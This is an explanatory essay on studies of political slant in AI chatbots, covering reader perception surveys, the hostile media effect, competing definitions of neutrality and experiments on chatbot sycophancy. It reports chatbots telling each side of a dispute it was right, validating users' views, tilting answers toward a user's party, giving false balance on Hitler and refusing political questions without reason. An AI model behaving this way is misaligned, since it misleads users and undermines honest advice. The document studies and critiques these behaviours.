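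One of the questions was whether to keep or abolish the death penalty. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an answer from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba that favoured abolition, arguing that execution gives people no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers judged it left-leaning. Hall reports that they rated an answer to the same question from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-slanted and one from Gemini as neutral. People who assumed that every AI answer was left-wing would not have rated Nova's that way.

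### What Democrats and Republicans saw

Harrison reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and the lean Republicans saw was stronger. Users perceived OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with a lean four times that of Google's. The models of xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok, came second. Every model's estimated lean was at least slightly to the left, but the averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

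Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to take a neutral stance and had people rate the new answers. Perceived slant fell, especially among Republicans. Readers trusted the more neutral answers more and said they were more likely to consider using the model that had written them, although the researchers describe this increase in interest as modest and attribute it to Republicans. They did not check whether these people went on to use the models.

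It is less clear what the instruction changed in the answers. The Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides, which is a change of substance. But the neutral answers across the models also used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", and the researchers think this ambivalent wording explains the lower ratings of slant. If they are right, a chatbot could lower its slant rating by sounding hesitant, and users might see little slant in the It-depends answer even though it leans toward abolition.

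A later round of the research, on models released by late summer 2025, also had people rate the quality of the answers. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers much higher in quality when readers had judged them unslanted. Partisans rated answers slanted toward their own side higher than other people did, but still below the unslanted ones. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole do not want a chatbot that echoes their politics. This evidence is weakened because judgments of slant and quality can affect each other. For example, someone who finds an answer badly argued may call it biased for that reason.

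### Why the ranking changed within months

In the late-summer round, readers judged Grok to be the most left-leaning of the major models. Gemini was again near neutral, and the others all leaned noticeably left. Part of the change at the top may come from the fact that the May ranking pooled each company's models, while Hall later compared individual ones. But Grok itself had also changed. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) summarises a New York Times test that put questions from an ideology survey to Grok over time. By 11 July, updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion. Whether a test shows Grok becoming more conservative that summer therefore depends on its mix of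 social and economic questions.

The results of automated tests also differed from human readers' judgments of Grok. In *New results of state of the art LLMs*, Rozado gave leading models four popular political questionnaires. Every model's average score was left of centre, but Grok-3's was the closest to the centre, whereas the readers in May had rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning. These results need not conflict, because a questionnaire records which options a model picks, while readers respond to whole paragraphs, including their reasons, emphasis and tone.

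A ranking can go out of date even if no company changes its model, because the parties change their positions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Republicans under Donald Trump have taken up positions that were recently far outside the American mainstream. A model that has always defended birthright citizenship, one of the 30 topics, may look more left-wing now than a few years ago. A single ranking also can't describe the answers every user gets, since the audit by the Center for Information Technology Policy found that ChatGPT's memory shifts answers slightly toward the user's own party.

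### Whether an AI model can do the judging

According to Hall, surveys of this size are too expensive to run regularly. A cheaper method is to have a language model rate the answers, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did when they studied their own models in 2025. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall compared model ratings with those of their human readers and found that the two often differed. Grimmer told Fox Business that models could write more neutrally on request but could not assess bias the way the respondents did.

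Sakhawat and colleagues' research on news articles points to one possible cause. The models they tested frequently labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A model that errs this way would judge a fair answer to be left-leaning. Khetan and Khetan's AI judges erred in the same direction when they scored a deliberately balanced text as liberal.

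Yet AI judges have done very well at the simpler task of sorting answers by which side's arguments they contain, as the Washington Post did. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, which criticises the Post's method, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of the newspaper's 180 labels. Anyone can check such labels against the text, but perceived slant also depends on the reader, so an AI judge that reliably finds the arguments may still predict poorly how a Republican in Ohio will feel about them.

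Answers are harder to label when they mention a view without taking it seriously. In the same post, labels from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched about 85% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the mismatches were answers that discussed right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence, which Claude labeled as presenting both sides. Human readers may well disagree about such answers too. The comparison by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used models from 2025, so current ones may predict human ratings better.

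Hall, who discloses paid advisory work for Meta on other matters, also argues that even with better models, the public is unlikely to trust ratings produced by the companies whose products are being rated. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT reduced this problem by using judges from two companies and hiding from them which answers were personalised, though one judge came from OpenAI.

### Whether partisans would call any answer biased

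A well-known drawback of asking the public about slant is that people who care strongly about an issue tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against their side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In the original study, *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in refugee camps in Beirut, and about Israel's responsibility for it. Of these students, 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had mixed or neutral feelings. On a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair, the pro-Israeli students rated the coverage 2.9 on average and the pro-Arab students rated it 6.7.

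The two sides even disagreed about what they had seen. Pro-Israeli students estimated that 57% of the references to Israel were unfavourable and 16% favourable, while pro-Arab students put the figures at 26% and 42%. Vallone and colleagues concluded that some of the perceived bias comes from such differences in perception and memory. They thought another part comes from partisans' belief that most of the good evidence supports their side, which makes a programme that gives each side equal time seem unfair even if they remember it perfectly. Within both partisan groups, those who knew more about the crisis saw more bias.

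The hostile media effect can explain why Republicans reported a stronger left lean than Democrats did, but not why many Democrats also reported one. The effect alone would have led Democrats to see a lean to the right. It may even make the Democrats' ratings more convincing. If partisanship makes people see an answer as further from their own side than it is, Democrats will underestimate a left lean, so one that they still notice is probably there. This argument is weaker for the late-summer results, in which Democrats saw a left lean in only three of five models.

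The hostile media effect also seems to require strong feelings. Before the Beirut study, Vallone and colleagues asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate articles about the 1980 election, which was already over, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those participants felt strongly about either candidate. A broad sample of Americans probably includes many who likewise don't feel strongly about school vouchers. The average over 30 topics could still hide a sizeable effect on the few topics that do provoke strong feelings, such as transgender rights.

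Disagreement between partisans doesn't show that a text is fair either, though editors sometimes take complaints from both sides as a sign of balance. In the Beirut study, neutral students gave the coverage an average rating of 3.8, much closer to the pro-Israeli rating than to the pro-Arab one. Similarly, a chatbot company that gets equal numbers of complaints from Democrats and Republicans learns little about whether its model is slanted.

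### When facts sound partisan

Readers may also mark an answer as left-leaning because it reports facts that Democrats like to cite. Tariffs were among the 30 topics, and *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* points out that there is ample evidence that they do harm, which most Republicans cited before Trump. On this view, it would be a mistake to count a chatbot's scepticism about tariffs as slant, because it follows the evidence.

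Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reply that their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot resolve, and that Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant on many of them. The reply works for the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what murderers deserve. It works less well for tariffs, where much of the dispute is over the factual question of who ends up paying. Agreement between the parties was a good answer to the hostile media effect, but it does not help much here, because Democrats and Republicans can both recognise a claim as something Democrats say and label it left-leaning, whether or not it is true.

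In the interview with Harrison, Hall conceded that what users find neutral may be factually wrong, and that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh perceptions of slant. The team planned to test questions on which the facts are clear. Hall suspected that readers might see bias even in the tone of an answer presented as purely factual.

### Judging slant on request

The American readers looked for slant because researchers asked them to. They also saw two answers side by side, which makes omissions much easier to spot. Someone who reads the Alibaba model's case against the death penalty next to an answer about victims' families can see what the first one leaves out. Ordinary users see only one answer and usually have some other purpose, such as finishing an essay. Fox Business quotes the researchers as saying they wanted to assess how users perceive the default slant of models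 "in practice". The readers' ratings show that people can perceive slant when they look for it, but not how often they would notice it in ordinary use.

A German study came closer to normal use. Voting advice applications, which are popular in Europe, are online questionnaires that compare a person's views with the parties' positions. For *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot version using OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave it to 331 Germans in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election. Participants could ask the chatbot anything about the election. It then asked for their views on up to ten policy statements and explained how these compared with the platforms of the parties they had chosen. The median session lasted about ten minutes.

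The researchers asked only afterwards whether the chatbot had favoured certain parties. Most participants thought it had been balanced, while 9.9% thought it had presented some parties somewhat more favourably and 1.6% much more favourably. None of the ten people who gave follow-up interviews could recall a specific example of bias. These figures are not directly comparable with the American ones, because the Germans judged a whole conversation and were asked about parties.

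Participants further to the right tended to report more bias. For each step to the right on an 11-point scale of political orientation, the odds of reporting more bias rose by a factor of 1.32 (p = 0.01). If that factor is the same at every step, the odds for two users five points apart differ by a factor of about four. The sample leaned left. Only 6.9% of participants favoured the centre-right CDU/CSU, which won 30.0% of the vote, and 7.3% favoured the far-right AfD, which won 15.9%. A sample that resembled the German electorate would probably have reported more bias.

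The German result could reflect a hostile media effect among right-leaning users, or a chatbot that really did treat their parties less well. Zhu and colleagues report trouble getting language models to produce consistently conservative arguments, which gives the second explanation some support. The Beirut study could separate perception from content because every student watched the same programmes, but in the German study each participant had a different conversation, and the researchers did not independently measure the slant of those conversations.

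## What would count as a neutral answer

People who call an answer slanted have different ideas of what a neutral one would look like. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it. Researchers and companies have still proposed several standards, and one reply to "Should the death penalty be abolished?" can meet some and fail others.

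### Refusals and answers with no visible slant

The simplest way to avoid taking sides is to decline the question. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and they list refusal among eight techniques for approximating it. A chatbot that won't discuss the death penalty gives the user no argument, and the user can see that it has refused, but the user also learns nothing about the issue. Fisher and colleagues warn that refusals can do harm, for instance by keeping members of a minority group from learning their rights.

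A chatbot can also dodge a question by giving related information. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks how much of a budget should go to schools and a chatbot that replies with the current share. Some users would take even that as an endorsement of the current share.

OpenAI considers refusing without good reason a form of bias. An earlier version of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, called refusing to discuss a topic "itself a form of agenda", according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*.

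Westwood, Grimmer and Hall counted an answer as neutral if readers perceived no slant in it. The It-depends answer might meet that standard because its tilt toward abolition is easy to miss. A refusal or a bland, unhelpful paragraph might also meet it.

### Covering every reasonable view

Another approach is to include every reasonable answer to the question. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls such a response Overton-pluralistic, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that people treat as acceptable in public debate. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it.

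In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a score called coverage, the share of viewpoints in the window that an answer represents. To find the viewpoints, they had 1,208 Americans write their own opinions and vote on one another's statements, then grouped people who voted alike. Each person answered three of 60 questions and rated how well eight models' answers represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). A viewpoint counted as covered if the people who held it gave the answer an average rating of at least 4.

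On gun control, for example, they found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only two of them would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. But about 61% of participants held one of those two views and 5% held the other, so weighting each view by its popularity would raise the score to 0.66. Which version is better depends on whether neutrality means treating viewpoints equally or treating people equally.

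The It-depends answer would probably score low on either version, because it leaves out the view that some murderers deserve to die. Real answers also scored low, with the eight models averaging 0.39. Counting a viewpoint as covered whenever any of the eight answers represented it would raise the score only to 0.69. The standard is strict, though, because an answer can mention a view fairly and still leave its holders feeling less than "mostly" represented.

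Coverage may conflict with looking neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with those of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall for the seven models and 15 questions that both studies included. Models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted to readers (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality), possibly because a generic centrist answer offends nobody but leaves most views out. However, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size among seven models.

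A chatbot could also raise its coverage by listing as many views as possible, including some that hardly anyone holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people support or consider defensible. Suppose people hold five defensible views on the death penalty, and a chatbot presents three of them plus one it made up. Its coverage is 3/5 and its validity is 3/4. Neither measure accounts for length, and Fisher and colleagues warn that an answer that includes every perspective can overwhelm the reader.

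### Treating mirrored requests alike

Anthropic's standard, which it calls even-handedness, applies to pairs of answers. One user might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of abolishing the death penalty and another for an essay against. Claude should help both with equal depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The essays can be one-sided as long as they are equally passionate, but Claude fails the standard if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one user and a few bullet points for the other.

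In November 2025, Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 such pairs covering 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic also measured how often responses acknowledged opposing views, and the highest rate was 46%, for Opus 4.1. This is no great fault, since many of the prompts asked for one-sided texts, but it shows that a high score for even-handedness is weak evidence that any single answer is balanced. A later Claude model, Opus 4.8, often gave only left-leaning arguments in the Washington Post's test. That is compatible with a high score, because a chatbot can help both sides equally on request and still favor one when someone asks a plain question.

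Models used as graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the even-handedness judgments, more than the 85% agreement Anthropic observed among human graders in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, in a manual check, GPT-5 was found to sometimes pass a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request.

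### OpenAI's kinds of bias

OpenAI defines neutrality by listing ways to fall short of it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes five:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint as illegitimate
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for just one
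- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The Yes and No answers on the death penalty both state an opinion as the chatbot's own. The It-depends answer does too when it calls error "the gravest concern", and its coverage is lopsided. The other kinds of bias depend on how the user phrases the question. If someone asks "Why does the state still murder people?", a chatbot that adopts the word "murder" amplifies the user's stance, and one that puts the word in scare quotes dismisses that stance.

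OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The worst model, o3, scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was slight on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations, because most of those responses have nothing to do with politics.

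OpenAI has since rewritten the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 2026). None of them is called neutrality. The closest may be human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An answer that gives both sides' reasons on the death penalty would serve that aim better than a verdict or a refusal. The blogger Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the new headings probably do not mean a new policy on contested questions.

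### Equal approval from opposing sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose that a neutral answer is one that people on both sides of an issue approve of equally and as much as possible. They base this on the view, taken from research on mediation, that the purpose of neutrality is to let people in conflict trust the same source.

Suppose four answers on the death penalty receive these invented approval scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

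| Answer | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

If equality were all that mattered, C would win. But both sides like B better than C, so choosing C would make everyone worse off for the sake of a tidy number. Stray and colleagues therefore discard any answer that another answer beats on one side without doing worse on the other. The answers that survive form the Pareto frontier. Here they are A, B and D, since moving from any of them to another always costs one side some approval. From the frontier, Stray and colleagues then pick the answer with the smallest gap, which is B. They call this the point of maximum equal approval:

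y* = argmin |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P

In this formula, s₁(y) and s₂(y) are the two sides' approval of an answer y, P is the Pareto frontier, and "argmin" means the answer with the smallest gap.

With only four answers, the frontier may not include one that both sides approve of equally, but it should if the wording can vary in endless small ways. Along the frontier, more approval from one side always means less from the other, so a continuous frontier that runs from answers one side prefers to answers the other side prefers must cross the line of equal approval exactly once. The answer at that crossing is the most balanced one on the frontier, whether imbalance is measured by the difference between the scores, their ratio or the lower of the two.

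The rule can greatly reduce one side's approval to make the two sides only slightly more equal. If we add an answer E that scores 0.95 with supporters and 0.67 with opponents, it belongs on the frontier because supporters prefer it to every other answer. B stays on the frontier because opponents slightly prefer it to E. Under the rule, B is still chosen over E, which lowers supporters' approval by 0.25 and raises opponents' by 0.01. Stray and colleagues accept that other kinds of balance may sometimes be preferable, such as approval in proportion to the size of each side.

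### What 7,434 Americans approved of

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 divisive American issues, including the death penalty, and took ten questions on each from Reddit posts, editing them lightly. The questions ranged from neutral ("Do you agree or disagree with the death penalty?") to angry ones from either side. Each of the 200 questions got eight answers of about 150 words, for a total of 1,600 answers. Five were the default responses of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one arguing for each side and a balanced one that gave each side a paragraph of the same length and ended with the trade-offs.

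The 7,434 participants each rated four answers without knowing which model had written them. Stray and colleagues sorted people by their position on the issue in question instead of by party. That matters for the death penalty, because opinions on it turned out to be only loosely related to the main liberal–conservative divide. A test of whether an answer favours Democrats or Republicans could therefore miss the disagreement that the question is about. To summarise across issues, they labelled one side of each as the more conservative:

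| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. The balanced answer was the point of maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer was on more than 15%. People's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that argued their own side. The drop was larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%, and moving money from the police to social services, where liberals' approval fell by 14%.

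Four of the five default responses pleased liberals more than conservatives, GPT's most of all. Grok's average was nearly even, but only because it leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. Grok's default was also a real example of answer C, since the balanced answer and Claude's default each pleased both liberals and conservatives more than it did. It reached the Pareto frontier on only 5% of issues. On school vouchers and hate speech, most of the defaults pleased conservatives more.

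These scores are lower than they may look. Stray and colleagues converted a five-point scale so that "neither agree nor disagree" counts as 0.5 and "agree" as 0.75, so an average of 0.68 means people leaned toward approving. Every issue had an answer that scored above 0.60 on both sides, which indicates mild acceptance.

Charged questions lowered approval significantly, especially for default responses. OpenAI's test had shown a similar pattern. Tests that use only calm, survey-style questions will therefore make chatbots look better than they do to an angry user.

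Participants also explained in their own words what they liked and disliked, and a language model sorted the comments by theme. They strongly disliked 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 7% of the defaults and 14% of the one-sided ones. The most common complaints about disliked defaults were that they were one-sided (49%), oversimplified the issue (43%) or ignored the user's own perspective (26%). Some participants found it dehumanising when an answer applied cost-benefit analysis to a moral question. Participants called 45% of the disliked balanced answers one-sided, although both sides had a paragraph of equal length. The hostile media effect would predict this. Others objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

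### Whether people rate neutrality or liking

Participants rated each answer on five statements: that they approved of it, that it was fair, that it was biased against their view, that it included their view, and that it summarised the issue well. They also rated whether they could trust the AI and would use it again. Once the researchers had reversed the scale for bias, all seven ratings were correlated. People who approved of an answer also tended to call it fair and unbiased. Stray and colleagues cite research on news which likewise found that ratings of accuracy, fairness and honesty reflect a single overall impression. They conclude that their statements all measure approval influenced by ideology.

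The survey's layout may have strengthened the pattern, because participants rated all the statements on one screen, right after reading the answer. But the layout doesn't easily explain why fairness ratings were, on average, no more than 2% lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued only the participant's own side. If participants had judged fairness by whether an answer presented both sides, the balanced answer should have scored far higher. Apparently people find an answer that agrees with them about as fair as a balanced one.

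A company that surveys its users and finds that they consider its chatbot fair may have learned only that they like what it tells them. Ratings of slant raise the same doubt, though Democrats who saw a left lean in chatbots were evidently not just reporting what they liked. Stray and colleagues' definition partly avoids this problem by requiring approval from people who disagree with one another. A chatbot can't win approval from both sides by arguing for one of them, but it could by telling each user what they want to hear, so the definition only works if people on both sides rate the same answer. This concern is realistic, since *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models cover fewer views once a user's own belief is known, which is a form of sycophancy.

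### When the facts are settled

Any standard that rewards presenting several sides risks false balance, which is treating a weak or false position as the equal of a sound one. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall recalls that a user asked Gemini in February 2024 whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. Gemini replied that both were bad and that it was up to each individual to decide. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* acknowledges the risk and attributes it to a badly drawn Overton window. But its definition allows a view into the window if enough people hold it, even if the view is false.

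Hall proposes separating the two kinds of question. A chatbot should set out the main perspectives where values conflict, and say so where the evidence is overwhelming. But one question often contains both kinds. A question about the death penalty, for example, can involve both the moral issue of whether murderers deserve to die and the factual issue of whether executions deter murder. A neutral answer could give both sides' moral reasons and still report that researchers have not shown a deterrent effect.

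Equal approval might discourage a chatbot from stating unwelcome facts, since approval is a poor guide to truth. Stray and colleagues limited their study to policy questions that depend on values, and they expect the rule to favour accuracy because people will mark an answer down for misleading arguments from the other side. But people may also mark it down for accurate statements they don't want to hear. A supporter of the death penalty who believes it deters crime might approve more of an answer that left out the research on deterrence. Stray and colleagues did not test which tendency is stronger and leave that to future work.

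They also argue that a dangerous idea is no longer fringe once it has enough followers to cause a public controversy, and that a faction shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They would make exceptions, such as for incitement to violence. These arguments are a reason to let people hear the idea described, but they do not require a chatbot to present a factual error as an open question.

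### Whether neutrality protects the status quo

Fisher and colleagues point out that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. A chatbot that declines to discuss the death penalty leaves the law as it is, which suits supporters in states that execute people and opponents in states that don't. A duty to be balanced can have the same effect. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Hall reports the criticism that it led networks to avoid such issues because they feared having to give everyone airtime.

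Stray and colleagues defend equal approval with three replies. First, equal approval gives a minority the same weight as the majority, which helps the side that is often less powerful. Second, openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other side to a different source. Third, people frequently disagree about which side is weaker. The first reply is good, but it only helps people who make up a recognisable side in a survey. Prisoners on death row, for example, have more at stake than anyone in whether the death penalty is abolished, but hardly any of them will be rating chatbot answers.

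### Whether full neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no answer can be completely neutral. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. The midpoint between left and right is a political position too. Judging whether an answer is neutral requires knowing what the developer intended, if the standard is intentions, or predicting the answer's effects, if the standard is consequences.

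The philosopher John Rawls drew a similar distinction between neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he held that the three could not all be achieved together and that neutrality of effect was impossible. Even if a developer does not aim to favour either side and the answer gives both equal space, it can still change the mind of a reader who had never heard of wrongful convictions. Stray and colleagues add that a chatbot designed never to change anyone's mind would have to withhold the facts most likely to do so.

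These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but some answers are still less partisan than others. Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree. The balanced answers in Stray and colleagues' study were closer to neutral than the one-sided ones by almost any of the standards above. The arguments do show that choosing a standard also involves values. Someone who cares most about keeping both sides talking to each other has reason to prefer equal approval, while someone who worries about overlooked minorities has reason to prefer coverage.

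Fisher and colleagues also point out that language models generate words partly at random, so even a model that is neutral on average may sometimes give a one-sided reply.

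## When agreement is mistaken for impartiality

A chatbot with a fixed slant gives everyone answers that lean the same way, so a newspaper can collect the answers and report the slant. A user can't find such a pattern in a sycophantic chatbot, because its viewpoint changes with the person asking and users don't see each other's conversations.

Researchers can test whether a chatbot simply agrees with its user by giving it both sides of the same dispute. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, took 1,591 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and gave a model a version of each from either side. With no special instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini cleared both parties of blame in 25% of the disputes. When the researchers instructed it to please the user above all, the figure rose to 63%. Had the two parties consulted the model separately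 in these cases, each would have thought that an outsider had weighed the facts and sided with them.

A chatbot can be sycophantic while contradicting the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you". They call this social sycophancy, which means affirming users themselves, including their actions and self-image. A test that measures only agreement with stated opinions would miss it.

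### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng and colleagues compared how 11 models and human advisers responded to general requests for advice. Among replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected what the user had done or planned to do, the models endorsed it in about 87% and the humans in 39%. These percentages exclude replies that took no explicit stance, which made up more than half of each model's replies, according to the preprint of the same research, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). On 2,000 posts whose writers the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

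Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected in *Science* that humans are probably sycophantic too, and that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people advise one another in real life. Cheng and colleagues replied that they had deliberately chosen third parties with no stake in the conflict. They conceded that any single human comparison is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a source of neutral opinion (exchange quoted in Simanaitis Says, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). Comparing chatbots with outsiders seems right for people who want a neutral opinion, though perhaps not for those who want a friend.

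Cheng and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still tend to agree with the user. In Naveed and Fain's tests on three sets of questions, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions agreed with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time. A model unaffected by the user's view would agree about half the time.

The best evidence on politics from real accounts is the Princeton audit, which found that ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly toward the user's own party. The participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. They told the researchers their politics, but the researchers never passed this on to ChatGPT, so the model could only have inferred it from their accounts.

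ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers repeated each question under both memory settings to measure how much the slant varies by chance. The Center for Information Technology Policy reports that a personalised and an unpersonalised answer differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two unpersonalised answers did. This is strong evidence that memory changes the slant (p < 0.001), but it doesn't show in which direction. The evidence that answers moved toward the user's party is weaker (p < 0.05).

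The audit may understate personalisation, since ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and rough location even with memory off. But not all personalisation is sycophancy. If a farmer asks about a Senate race, an answer that focuses on farm policy is relevant, and it may also favour the party the farmer already supports. The shift was also so small that most readers probably wouldn't notice it.

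### A chatbot that agrees seems unbiased

Stronger agreement does affect people's views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people that compared chatbots that validated participants' political views with chatbots that challenged them. Participants first stated how strongly they supported gun control and how certain they were, then talked to a chatbot (Iyer, 2025, *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*). A later experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Short conversations with an agreeing chatbot made views more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04 points. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

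Participants considered the chatbots that agreed with them unbiased and those that disagreed highly biased. The researchers had instructed both kinds to take a side, so participants recognized the bias only when a chatbot disagreed with them.

Published accounts agree about the chatbots that validated people but conflict on whether the disagreeing ones moderated people's views. According to the abstract of the September 2025 version, the disagreeing chatbots lowered extremity and certainty. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports the same, and Iyer puts the drop in extremity at 2.28 points. But Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* reports that these chatbots did not reduce extremity. Particle.news is a news aggregator and gives no figure, so the abstract is more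 reliable unless a revision has changed the result.

The effect of such a chatbot would be easy to miss in a survey of average opinion. Suppose equal numbers of people support and oppose gun control, and supporters average 70 on a 100-point scale while opponents average 30. If a chatbot pushed each group 2.68 points further from the middle, the gap between them would grow from 40 points to about 45, but the overall average would stay at 50. A chatbot with a fixed slant would move the average.

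In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effect of a sycophantic chatbot's facts from the effect of its validation. Some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots gave facts to support their side, and others didn't. People who talked to an agreeing chatbot ended up with more extreme views than those who talked to a disagreeing one only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A company that removed the compliments but kept the one-sided facts might therefore make its chatbot less pleasant but just as polarising.

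### "Objective" advice about personal quarrels

Cheng and colleagues found a similar misjudgment outside politics. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply. In one dispute, a man told his family at Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. The sycophantic reply said he was "not in the wrong", while the other called him inconsiderate. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

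After the real-life discussions, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the other model. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Even so, they trusted the model 8% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

The comparison model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the experiment can't separate the effect of approval from the effect of blame. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. If that is common, users may think a chatbot has taken their side in a quarrel even when its reply is neutral.

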